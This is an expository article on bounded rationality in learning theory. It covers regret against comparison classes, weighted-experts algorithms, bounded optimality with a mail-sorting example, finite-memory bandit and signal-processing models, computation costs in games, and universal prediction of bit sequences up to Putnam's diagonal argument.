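# Bounded rationality in learning: judging agents with limited computation against simple strategies

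## Regret, comparison classes and the cost of computation

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents decide, or ought to decide, with limited time, memory and information. The subject goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon in the 1950s, and economists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on it since. Part of it concerns learning, in which an agent makes a long series of choices, sees how they turn out, and ought to improve. Theorists mostly judge how well the agent has learned by comparing it with a set of strategies. They find the strategy in the set that would have earned the most and measure how much less the agent earned.

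A strategy here is any rule that turns what the learner has observed so far into its next prediction or action. The set that the theorist picks is the comparison class (other authors write of reference classes, touchstone classes or sets of experts). Regret is then a subtraction:

regret = total reward of the best strategy in the class − total reward of the learner

Suppose a learner guesses each morning whether the day will be wet or dry, and earns one point for a right guess. Over ten days the weather is wet, wet, wet, dry, wet, dry, dry, dry, dry, dry. The learner guesses wet on the first morning, and after that it guesses whichever weather has been more common so far. On a tie it repeats yesterday's weather. It is right on days 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 10, so it earns six points.

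| Comparison class | Strategies in it | Best score | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always wet" and "always dry" | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| The same two, plus "same as yesterday" (starting with wet) | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Every fixed schedule with at most one change | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Every fixed schedule of ten guesses | 1,024 | 10 | 4 |

The learner made the same guesses in every row, but it looks faultless against the two constant guesses and mediocre against all schedules. The bottom row is not a fair test, because one of the 1,024 schedules always matches the weather exactly, so the best score is always ten. If a coin decided the weather, every learner would average five right guesses and a regret of five, or T/2 over T days. Because no learner can meet this standard, it gives no reason to prefer one way of learning to another.

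The zero in the top row was partly luck. If the weather had alternated between dry and wet, starting with dry, the same learner would have been wrong on all ten days, while either constant guess would have been right on five. Any deterministic learner can fail this way, because some sequence of weather contradicts every guess it makes. Theorists therefore let the learner randomise and look for guarantees that hold for every possible sequence. A learner is said, slightly misleadingly, to have "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

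External regret compares the learner with fixed actions, as in the top row. It scores those actions on the rewards that came up, as if the learner's choices had not influenced them. This is harmless when the rewards depend on something the learner can't affect, such as the weather. When opponents react to the learner, policy regret accounts for how they would have responded to a different strategy. Swap regret compares the learner with systematic replacements of its own actions, such as playing B every time it played A.

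### Weighting the strategies

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) starts with an easy case that shows where such guarantees come from. One of N strategies for guessing bits never errs, but the learner does not know which. The learner follows the majority of the strategies that have made no mistakes so far. Each time that majority is wrong, at least half of these strategies are eliminated, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is nine for N = 1,000. Doubling the number of strategies raises this limit by one.

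Usually no strategy is perfect, and throwing one out after a single mistake would be rash. The weighted-experts algorithm reduces its weight instead:

1. Give each of the N strategies a weight of 1.
2. In each round, work out what every strategy would do now. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and do the same.
3. Observe the reward, between 0 and 1, that each strategy would have earned in this round.
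4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η(1 − reward)), where η is a small positive number that the learner sets in advance. A strategy that earned 1 keeps its weight, and one that earned 0 loses the most. Return to step 2.

Step 3 requires full feedback, meaning that the learner sees what every choice would have earned. The algorithm cannot run unmodified under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only what its own choice earned.

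With η = √(8 ln N / T), expected regret after T rounds is at most √((T ln N)/2) for any sequence of rewards. The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N and ends no lower than the weight of the best strategy alone, e^(−ηM), where M is the reward that strategy missed. In each round, the logarithm of the total falls by at least η times the learner's expected missed reward, minus a correction of at most η²/8. Together, these bounds imply an expected regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the stated η makes the two terms equal. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that when N and T are large, some environments force almost this much regret on any learner.

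With T = 10,000 rounds and N = 1,000 strategies, η is about 0.074, so a strategy that earns nothing in a round loses some 7% of its weight. Regret, averaged over the learner's random draws, is at most about 186, or less than 2% of the number of rounds. With 99% probability, bad luck in the draws adds no more than about 152. A learner that does not know T beforehand can shrink η as it goes, which roughly doubles the bound of 186.

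Now let N be 2 to the power 1,000, a number with 302 digits. The logarithm of N is only about a hundred times larger than before, so the bound rises tenfold, to about 1,862. More rounds can make up for this increase. After a million rounds, the bound on regret per round falls to what it was for the small class after 10,000. The computation is a much bigger problem, because step 2 of the plain algorithm has to run every strategy in every round. A machine that ran a billion billion strategies per second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds to finish the first round.

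Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, asked whether a learner could run faster with an oracle that returns, in a single step, the strategy with the best record on any collection of past rounds. The oracle cuts the total time needed to push regret per round below a set level from roughly N to roughly √N, and they proved that no algorithm can beat this in general. For the huge class, √N is still about 10¹⁵⁰. In ordinary statistical learning, where the examples come at random from a fixed source, the same oracle lets a learner finish in time proportional to log N.

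### Why limited agents need a limited class

The worry about computation is older than the theory of regret. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that the "economic man" of textbooks is assumed to have ample knowledge of his situation and enough computational skill to find his best option. Simon wanted rationality to fit the computing capacities organisms actually have, and he proposed treating those capacities as constraints on the problem. For example, a person selling a house might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. According to Lindsay McSweeney's introduction to a reprint of the paper, the phrase "bounded rationality" dates from 1957.

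In a later essay, *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, Simon argued that theorists should not prescribe a solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. His example was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through many cities. Checking every route would find the shortest, but as the number of cities grows, there are soon too many routes for any computer to check. He also reported that expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move.

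The statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person assigns a probability to every claim, chooses the option with the highest expected value, and does both in accordance with the logical implications of everything they know. In 1967 he considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so complying fully with the theory would mean computing it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. Ian Hacking, who opened an essay with Savage's passage on this, thought the problem "entirely general", since it applies to logical consequences as well as to the digits of pi.

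Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent can carry out every relevant computation and knows whether every relevant logical claim is true. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that this assumption gives realistic agents no usable advice on hard problems and leads to contradictions when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent. A comparison class of fast strategies eases the problem with predicting digits of pi. If no fast strategy predicts remote digits better than chance, a learner that treats them as coin flips does at least as well as every strategy in the class.

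One could instead try to describe the best program for a given machine, a standard called bounded optimality. Orton (2023), in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, explains why general theories of this kind rarely yield explicit recommendations. For a game that players win by factoring large numbers, a theory of optimal limited play would have to include specific claims about the best factoring program, and such questions are among the hardest in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Regret avoids this problem because a learner can do about as well as the best strategy in a class even if nobody knows in advance which one it is. But if every strategy in the class is bad, a learner with no regret may be bad too.

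### What makes a strategy simple

The crudest way to restrict a comparison class is to limit N, the number of strategies in it. Simon's 1955 paper already has a restriction of this kind, since its agent "considers" only some of the alternatives open to it. But a small class can still include a strategy that requires too much computation. A class whose only member is "play perfect chess" has N = 1 and adds no statistical difficulty, yet no existing machine could run that strategy.

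Theorists also restrict how long a strategy may take. Computer scientists usually count a task as feasible if some program does it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays below a fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of 100 symbols, a program that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. This is only a rough guide, since a program that takes n⁵⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be practical. No single polynomial limits the running times of all polynomial-time strategies, so a learner that has to run every one of them cannot itself finish in polynomial time. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly set a specific time limit that may grow from round to round, and they mention other possible classes, such as all computer programs of 8 megabytes. That class has around 2 to the power 64 million members. With so many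 strategies, the weighted-experts algorithm's regret bound would be larger than the number of rounds until about round 22 million, so it would guarantee nothing before then.

Memory is a different resource from time. A finite-state machine is a strategy whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, lists its parts: a finite set of states, an initial state, an output function that assigns an action to each state, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current one and the latest observation. "Same as yesterday" needs two states, one for guessing wet and one for guessing dry, and each day's weather determines the next morning's state. The learner in the ten-day example follows a rule that is easy to compute, but no finite-state machine can follow it indefinitely, because the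 lead of one kind of weather over the other can exceed any fixed number of states. Rubinstein intends the machine as an abstract description of how a player thinks. Much early work on bounded rationality, as Orton recounts, measured a player's limits by the number of states.

A class can also be simple in the sense that competing with it takes little computation, however many members it has. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, for example, there are more than 10⁶⁶ schedules that change action at most ten times. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe the fixed share forecaster, which keeps only 1,000 weights, one per action. After each ordinary update it spreads a small share of the total weight, here about a thousandth, evenly over all the actions, so that no weight falls too low to recover if its action later does well. Its choices have exactly the same probabilities as if the plain algorithm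 had weighted every schedule separately, with smaller starting weights for schedules that change often. Its regret against the best of these schedules is at most about 880. The saving in computation depends on how much the schedules have in common, and for 10⁶⁶ unrelated strategies Hazan and Koren's √N lower bound still applies.

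## The best program for a given machine: a mail sorter and a slot-machine player

Bounded optimality compares an agent with every program that its own machine could run, and with no others. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian criticized three other accounts of rationality, then proposed this standard as the goal of artificial intelligence research.

A perfectly rational agent always acts to maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed. Working out the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually reaches the choice that was right when it began to think, but a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. Metalevel rationality takes thinking time into account by requiring the agent to carry out, for each decision, whichever computations give the best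 result within the time available. But choosing those computations is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality requires only that the program as a whole does at least as well as any other program for that machine, so each individual decision need not be the best one.

To state this exactly, let M be a machine and L the set of all programs that it can run. A program l on M responds to each history of observations with an action, or with no action if it is still computing. In an environment E, it brings about some course of events, whose utility is V(l, M, E). The designer does not know which environment the agent will face and gives each a probability p(E). A bounded-optimal program is one that maximises

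Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L.

Perfect rationality maximises the same sum, but over all functions from observations to actions, including those that no program on M can compute in time. Suppose the machine is a personal computer playing tournament chess against grandmasters. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move if it had enough time, but in a tournament it would run out of time and lose. The computer can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one has the best expected score. That program has an expected policy regret of zero against L.

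### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian could not identify the best chess program, so they studied an automated mail sorter instead. The sorter reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its software is a set of recognition procedures, each with a running time and a quality (here, the probability of reading the postcode correctly). A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the output of the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

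When the deadline is known and fixed, it is enough to run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is instead a fixed penalty c for each second of delay, the best program is the procedure that maximizes quality minus c times running time. Lists of more than one procedure become useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine has three procedures.

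| Procedure | Running time | Quality | Value if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 |

B alone finishes before the deadline half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The list "A, then B" is worth the same, because the deadline falls after A has finished but before B has with probability 0.5, and after both with probability 0.3, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If A took one second instead of two, the list would be worth 0.30 and would beat any single procedure. With many procedures, there are too many lists to try them all, but at least one best list runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, and Russell and Subramanian give an efficient method for finding it.

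The simulated sorter had 40 neural networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for t seconds read the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), and the sorter could also reject a letter at once. The sorter did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best list earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware, and its lead grew as the gaps between letters became less regular.

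### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality can be fragile, because a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Computer scientists avoid a similar difficulty with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether a sorting algorithm takes n log n steps or n², but not whether each step could be twice as fast. Asymptotic bounded optimality extends this tolerance to agents. A program l meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

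V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here V* is the utility in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times the memory). Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine because giving the program more time makes no sense when the program itself trades time against quality and the next letter arrives whether or not the program has finished.

Under this weaker standard, one program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, until the actual deadline arrives. If that happens after t seconds, the first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than 4t. A machine four times as fast has therefore finished those programs by time t, and its answer is at least as good as any the ordinary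 machine could have produced by then.

With the three procedures in the table, this universal program runs A, then A again, then C. On the fast machine, C finishes after 2.75 seconds. On the ordinary machine, it finishes after 11 seconds, which is too late to be useful, and the program is worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best list. The factor of four therefore matters a good deal on the ordinary machine. The program also needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop at the deadline if a signal announces it. If there is no fixed deadline but delay costs money, someone has to set a target quality, because the right time to stop depends on the cost per second.

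### A gambler with 17 bits of memory

The mail sorter has limited time. Other models limit memory, and a standard test for them is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines ("arms") that pay out with fixed but unknown probabilities. In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, Liu and Halpern designed finite-state machines to play it.

The main design uses Simon's idea of accepting the first option that is good enough. The player starts with an aspiration level of 99.5%, tries the first arm and keeps a counter. At aspiration level a, a payout raises the counter by one with probability 1 − a, and a miss lowers it by one with probability a. If the arm pays out with probability p, the counter moves on average by p(1 − a) − (1 − p)a = p − a per play, so it tends to rise when the arm is better than the aspiration level and fall when it is worse. The player moves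 to the next arm if the counter reaches −3 and settles on the current arm for good if it reaches +20. If every arm fails, the player lowers its aspiration level by one percentage point and tries them all again. With 50 arms, 100 aspiration levels and 23 counter values, the player needs 115,000 states, which fit into 17 bits.

Liu and Halpern simulated 50,000 plays with 50 arms, using a version of the machine that first lowers its aspiration in coarse steps to find the right range. On average, it ended up with an arm whose payout probability was 0.008 below the best arm's. Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, came within 0.003. But it keeps exact counts for every arm, so it is not a finite-state machine. A cruder method that also keeps exact counts but occasionally plays a random arm fell short by 0.025.

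The comparison class contains only 50 strategies, each of which plays one arm forever and needs a single state. Even so, Liu and Halpern prove that no finite-state player can guarantee no regret against it. If the player can reach a state from which it will play the same arm forever, a run of luck can lead it there even when that arm is not the best, and it then loses a little on every later play. If it can never reach such a state, it keeps returning to inferior arms, and with finitely many states the rate at which it does so cannot shrink to zero. Adding states can make the loss as small as we like, but the learner may then need far more memory than any of the strategies it competes with.

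The player also shares some habits that psychologists have described in people. It starts out too optimistic and drops an arm after a few losses, while a lucky streak can keep it on a mediocre arm for ever. Rejecting arms quickly makes sense because a rejected arm gets another chance at a lower aspiration level, whereas acceptance is final. Liu and Halpern did not show that this is the best player with 115,000 states, and they did not compare it with records of actual gamblers. Their other design, a knockout tournament between arms, uses slightly fewer states and came slightly closer to the best arm, at 0.007. They prefer the aspiration-level player as a model of people partly because the tournament alternates between two arms at every play, and few gamblers would keep walking between two machines.

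### Evidence that a small memory should ignore

The economist Andrea Wilson proved optimality for a simpler task in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2003). In her model, the world is permanently in one of two conditions, H or L, which are equally likely at the start. A decision-maker receives a long series of signals, h or l, each of which points to the true condition with probability ρ, greater than one half. After each signal, the series has a small chance of ending, and the decision-maker must then guess which condition holds. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would track how many more h signals than l signals had arrived, and after a long enough series would almost certainly guess correctly.

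Wilson's decision-maker has only N memory states. When the series is likely to be long and N is at least three, the best rule arranges the states in a line from "most convinced of L" to "most convinced of H" and starts in the middle. Each h signal moves the decision-maker one step towards H, and each l signal moves it one step towards L. In the two end states, the decision-maker almost always ignores contrary signals.

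The end states hold the best information, so the decision-maker wants to be in one of them when the series stops. That is a reason to leave them rarely. But if the decision-maker never left, a short run of misleading signals early on would settle the matter for good, and being in an end state would prove less. The best compromise is a small probability of leaving, and this probability shrinks as the expected length of the series grows, though slowly enough to allow many changes of mind. In the limit, the top state carries the same conviction as N − 1 signals of h and none of l, and the decision-maker guesses correctly with probability

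1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1)).

With five states and signals that are right 60% of the time, the decision-maker's accuracy is about 84%. It would be only 69% if the decision-maker never left an end state after reaching it.

Over a short series of signals, this rule produces first-impression bias. A decision-maker with three memory states starts in the middle, and the first signal moves them to an end state, where later evidence has almost no effect. The rule can also make two people's beliefs diverge when they see the same evidence. For example, say two people each have four memory states, numbered 1 to 4 from L to H, and one starts in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive the signals l, h, h. The l moves the first person to state 1, where they will probably stay and ignore both h signals. The second person drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Each is then surer of the view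 they began with. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and nearly all became more convinced of their original positions. In a long enough series, however, the most recent signals matter more than the early ones.

If there are more than two kinds of signal, the best rule for a long series ignores all but the strongest signal on each side. *Forgetful Updating and Stubborn Decision-Makers* (Hu, 2023) traces the basic approach to a 1970 paper by Hellman and Cover. *Econometrica* published Wilson's revised version in 2014, and economists still build on models of this type. For example, *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) models a receiver with finite memory who learns from a better-informed sender. The sender decides whether to produce evidence but cannot fake it.

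The optimal amount of stubbornness depends on the environment. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a world that switches between good and bad with probability 1/1000 each round. A risky action pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, while a safe action pays nothing and yields no information. An agent who always knew whether the world was good or bad would earn 0.5 per round on average. A simple machine with five states earned more than 0.4. Like Wilson's decision-maker, it ignores weak signals, but it does not linger in its end states, because an agent that holds on to old conclusions reacts too late when the world changes. So anyone who defends a bias as the best use of a small memory also has to show that the bias suits the environment.

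### Charging for computation

A theorist can lower an agent's utility for using more computation instead of capping how much it uses. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game in which the player sees a long odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing earns $1. In traditional game theory, the best choice is to compute the answer, however long the number is. In Halpern and Pass's model, the player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on the program's running time as well as its answer, so the best program passes when the number is long enough.

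The same approach gives a simpler explanation of first-impression bias. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), a decision-maker gets 1 point for guessing a hidden bit correctly and loses a small amount for each signal read. Suppose that signals are right 60% of the time, that each one read takes away 0.02 points, and that the decision-maker must choose in advance how many to read. One signal gives a 60% chance of a correct guess, three give 64.8% and five give 68.3%. After the deductions, the expected scores are 0.580, 0.588 and 0.583, so the best plan is to read three signals and ignore any later ones, which means that this decision-maker, unlike Wilson's, never reconsiders.

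In *An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (2006), Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai attach a price to every strategy in a game. In their example, two players compete at computer chess for $100,000, and each can buy program A for $10,000 or program B for $50,000. Whatever Black buys, choosing B over A raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points. That is worth $38,000, less than the extra $40,000 B costs, so White buys A. For Black the gain is 42 points, worth $42,000, so Black buys B. Black therefore wins 87% of the time, although both players face the same prices and White has the advantage when they use the same program.

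With such prices, the game is no longer zero-sum, because neither player receives the money. Ben-Sasson and colleagues make it zero-sum again by imagining that each player pays the cost to the opponent. This does not change how players rank their own strategies, because the amount each receives depends only on the opponent's choice. Each player's regret is therefore the same in both games. In two-player zero-sum games, the average play of two no-regret learners approaches equilibrium, so it also does when strategies have prices. The players can learn this way even if they see only their own payoffs.

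Ben-Sasson and colleagues point out that a cap is a special case of a penalty, because strategies up to the limit carry no penalty and anything beyond it carries an infinite one. Penalties are more flexible than caps, but this is also their weakness. Halpern and Pass concede that if the penalties on the alternatives are large enough, any strategy that a program can carry out becomes the best one. An explanation based on penalties is therefore only as good as the independent evidence for them. Penalties can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that choosing at random carries a larger penalty than always making the same move. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as random choice and avoids the extra penalty, so neither player randomises. But with fixed moves, at least one player always wants to switch.

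### Who finds the best program?

Neither the cap on computation nor the penalty for using it accounts for the work of finding the best program. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that in their basic model, players already know the penalty for running each program and incur none for working out which is best. Russell and Subramanian's definition requires a probability for every environment, and their method for composing lists starts from known qualities, running times and deadline probabilities. If the agent had to work all of this out before acting, it would face a harder problem than the original one, which was the objection to metalevel rationality.

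The theory needs the probabilities. For a single number, the best program in the primality game prints the correct answer without computing anything, as Halpern and Pass observe. It succeeds for the same reason that one of the 1,024 weather schedules always matches the weather. Only an average over many numbers distinguishes a good method from a lucky guess. In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Pass let the decision-maker be unsure how long a program will run and whether its answer is right, but someone still has to calculate which program is best given those doubts.

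The best reply is that the designer and the agent need not be the same. An engineer can search for a good program once, on a large computer with no deadline, and the sorter then benefits on every letter. A metalevel-rational agent must repeat its search at each decision. The designer also doesn't need complete knowledge. The universal program works without the deadline probabilities if the machine is four times as fast. Halpern and colleagues found that in their changing world, how often the agent should try the risky action depends on the machine's number of states, but that larger machines lost little when they used the best setting for five states.

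Russell and Subramanian also show that a designer can learn the procedures from examples. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm looks for the most accurate procedure and estimates its quality. If each procedure is within ε of the best for its running time and each estimate is within ε′ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε′. With ε = 0.02 and ε′ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the errors shrink, if the procedures come from a class in which such learning is feasible. The theorem takes the running times and deadline probabilities as given and assumes that the letters keep coming from the same source. The learning also happens outside the agent, so it uses none of the computing time on the agent's own machine.

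This is a good answer for the mail sorter, where the designer has a short list of procedures and plenty of sample letters. It is much weaker for chess, where the definition guarantees that a best program exists but gives no practical way to find it. An agent that starts out without knowing its environment and has no designer to help it needs a standard it can meet by learning on its own machine, such as the one Oesterheld and colleagues propose.

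## Predicting a sequence of bits: from constant guesses to all computable predictors

Whether a learner can meet such a standard depends on the comparison class. Guessing the next bit of a sequence is the same as the wet-or-dry task, with 0 and 1 as the outcomes. We can enlarge the comparison class without changing this task.

### Two constant guesses

The smallest class worth considering contains "always 0" and "always 1". In 1957 the statistician James Hannan proved that a player in a repeated game can have no external regret, whatever the opponent does. Hannan's player adds random noise to each action's past total and picks the action with the highest sum. Also in the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell derived the same guarantee from a more general theorem about games in which a player keeps several scores at once.

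In *The prediction of sequences*, a memorandum from 1955, Blackwell (2003) considered an observer who watches a sequence of bits for as long as they like and then predicts that the next two bits will not be 1 followed by 0. Fair coin flips produce that pair a quarter of the time, so no observer can guarantee being right with probability above 3/4. Blackwell proved that an observer can guarantee a probability as close to 3/4 as they like on every sequence, but cannot guarantee 3/4 itself.

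In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out which error rates a predictor can achieve across all 2ⁿ sequences of n bits. Suppose each sequence has a target for the expected number of mistakes, and changing one bit of a sequence never changes its target by more than one. According to *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (2016), Cover showed that some randomised predictor meets all the targets if and only if they average n/2. They cannot average less because any predictor can be expected to get half of a series of fair coin flips wrong, so a predictor that does well on some sequences must do badly on others.

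This determines the smallest regret that a predictor can guarantee against the two constant guesses. Over all 1,024 sequences of ten bits, the better constant guess averages 3.77 mistakes and any predictor averages five. The average regret is therefore 1.23, so no predictor can guarantee less, and Cover's theorem implies that some predictor has a regret of exactly 1.23 on every sequence. For long sequences, the smallest guaranteed regret is about 0.399√n, or 4 extra mistakes in 100 bits and 40 in 10,000. The general bound for weighted experts is 5.9 extra mistakes in 100 bits.

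*On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1998) describes an algorithm due to Chung that achieves the minimum. For the two constant guesses, the predictor flips a coin for every bit after the next one, combines the results with the bits already seen, and guesses the majority value, flipping another coin if there is a tie. On a sequence of two bits, this means guessing the first at random and then repeating it. The expected number of mistakes is 0.5 on 00 and 11 and 1.5 on 01 and 10, in each case 0.5 more than the better constant guess makes.

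On the sequence 010101…, the same recipe makes about 5,040 mistakes in 10,000 bits. Its regret is 40, because each constant guess is wrong 5,000 times. But a two-state machine that starts by guessing 0 and switches its guess after every bit is never wrong. Adding this machine to the class raises the regret from 40 to 5,040.

### All finite-state machines

Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, took the class of all finite-state machines. Suppose a machine with S states has run through n bits. For each state s, let N(s,0) and N(s,1) be the number of times that a 0 or a 1 came next while the machine was in that state. The best fixed guess for the state is whichever bit was more common, so the smallest share of mistakes this machine could have made is

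(1/n) · Σ min{N(s,0), N(s,1)}, summed over the states.

The lowest such share among all machines with S states is πₛ(x₁…xₙ). The finite-state predictability of an infinite sequence x is then

π(x) = lim (S → ∞) lim sup (n → ∞) πₛ(x₁…xₙ),

a number between 0 for a perfectly predictable sequence and 1/2 for a totally unpredictable one. The order of the limits matters. A machine with n states can store any n bits and recite them, so if S could grow along with n, every sequence would count as perfectly predictable. The definition avoids this by letting each machine face an endless sequence before a larger machine takes its place.

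A learner given the right machine to imitate could keep a separate constant-guess predictor for each of the machine's states. Feder and colleagues use one that does not require the sequence length n in advance. After t bits, it estimates the share of the more common bit as (its count + 1)/(t + 2). If the estimate is at least 1/2 + ε, with ε = 1/(2√(t + 2)), it always guesses that bit. Below that threshold, the probability of guessing that bit falls gradually towards 1/2. The predictor's expected regret after n bits is at most √(n + 1) + 1/2. The gradual change is essential because a predictor that always guesses the more common bit, and flips a coin only on exact ties, is wrong 75% of the time on 010101….

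A learner that does not know which machine to imitate could run all S-state machines side by side and treat the combination as one big machine. Feder and colleagues use this only to prove that a universal predictor exists. There are S²ˢ ways to choose the transitions between S states, and the combined machine has to track the current state of every resulting machine, so it has 65,536 states for S = 2, and for S = 3 the number of states has 348 digits.

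Markov predictors, which look only at the last k bits, can replace finite-state machines and take less computation. The best Markov predictor's share of mistakes is at most √(ln S / (2(k + 1))) higher than that of the best machine with S states. With k = 34, for example, its share is at most ten percentage points higher than that of any two-state machine. The gap is small even though a finite-state machine can remember something that happened arbitrarily long ago. Knowing which of S states a machine is in provides at most log₂ S bits of information about everything that follows, and when spread over k + 1 guesses, that information helps little with any one of them.

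To match machines of every size, the learner has to increase k as it sees more bits. If k grows too slowly, the learner takes too long to notice long patterns. If k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of bits seen, most strings of k bits have come up too rarely for the learner to know what follows them.

Feder and colleagues use the Lempel–Ziv data-compression algorithm to determine how many earlier bits each prediction depends on. The algorithm cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that is not already a phrase. For example, it cuts 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100. The predictor groups bits by the part of the current phrase that comes before them and runs a separate constant-guess predictor on each group.

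| Current phrase so far | Bits that have followed | Next guess |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0, with probability 0.79 |

Each finished phrase opens a new group, in which the first guess is a coin flip. Since no phrase occurs twice, phrases have to get longer, and the number of phrases becomes a vanishing fraction of the number of bits. For any fixed k, only the first k bits of each phrase have a context shorter than k. All the other guesses use at least as much recent history as a Markov predictor of order k. The Lempel–Ziv predictor therefore does as well in the long run as every Markov predictor, and so as well as every finite-state machine, without needing the number of states in advance.

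The excess share of mistakes may take a very long time to become small, since the bound on it shrinks like 1/√(log n). Halving the bound's value at a thousand bits takes a trillion bits. The predictor's memory also grows with every phrase, so the predictor lies outside the class it competes with. Meron and Feder (2004), in *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences*, studied learners that are themselves confined to K states and derived bounds on the regret they can achieve.

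How far a sequence can be compressed limits the error rate of the best predictor but does not determine it. If the best finite-state compressor halves the length of a sequence, the best finite-state predictor may be wrong from 11% to 25% of the time. The error rate is 25% if every second bit is a coin flip and the rest are certain, and 11% if all the bits are equally uncertain.

### All computable predictors

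Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), produces a string of bits that no finite-state machine predicts better than random guessing in the long run. A short program that counts predicts every bit correctly. Such a program is a computable predictor, meaning a program that, given any finite string of bits, eventually prints a guess. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules out admitting every computable predictor, natural as that seems after this example. The argument was part of his critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal inductive logic.

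Let p be any deterministic computable predictor, and construct a sequence as follows.

1. Run p before any bits have appeared, and let x₁ be the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on x₁, and let x₂ be the opposite of its guess.
3. Continue in the same way: run p on x₁…xₙ, and let xₙ₊₁ be the opposite of its guess.

Because p always produces a guess, every step of the construction finishes, so a program can carry it out and the sequence is computable. The predictor that runs p and guesses the opposite is also computable, and it is right about every bit, while p is wrong about every bit. After n rounds, p therefore has a regret of n, the largest possible. Applied to the majority learner, this construction produces the alternating weather that made that learner wrong on all ten days.

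Randomising protected the learner against small classes of predictors, but Legg (2018) explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* why it does not help against all computable predictors. A program can estimate how likely the learner p is to guess 1, and generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit that p is less likely to guess. On that sequence p does no better than random guessing, up to the error in the estimate, while some other computable predictor is always right.

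The main obstacle to learning from all computable predictors is that no program can tell in general which other programs will always produce a guess and which will at some point run forever, so a learner that waits for all of them may wait forever too. The infinite number of predictors is a lesser problem, since a learner can give them smaller and smaller starting weights. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, sets the main obstacle aside. Its predictor combines all programs, with more weight on shorter ones, and quickly learns to predict any computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even a computation that keeps revising its answer cannot approximate AIXI, an agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff's theory.

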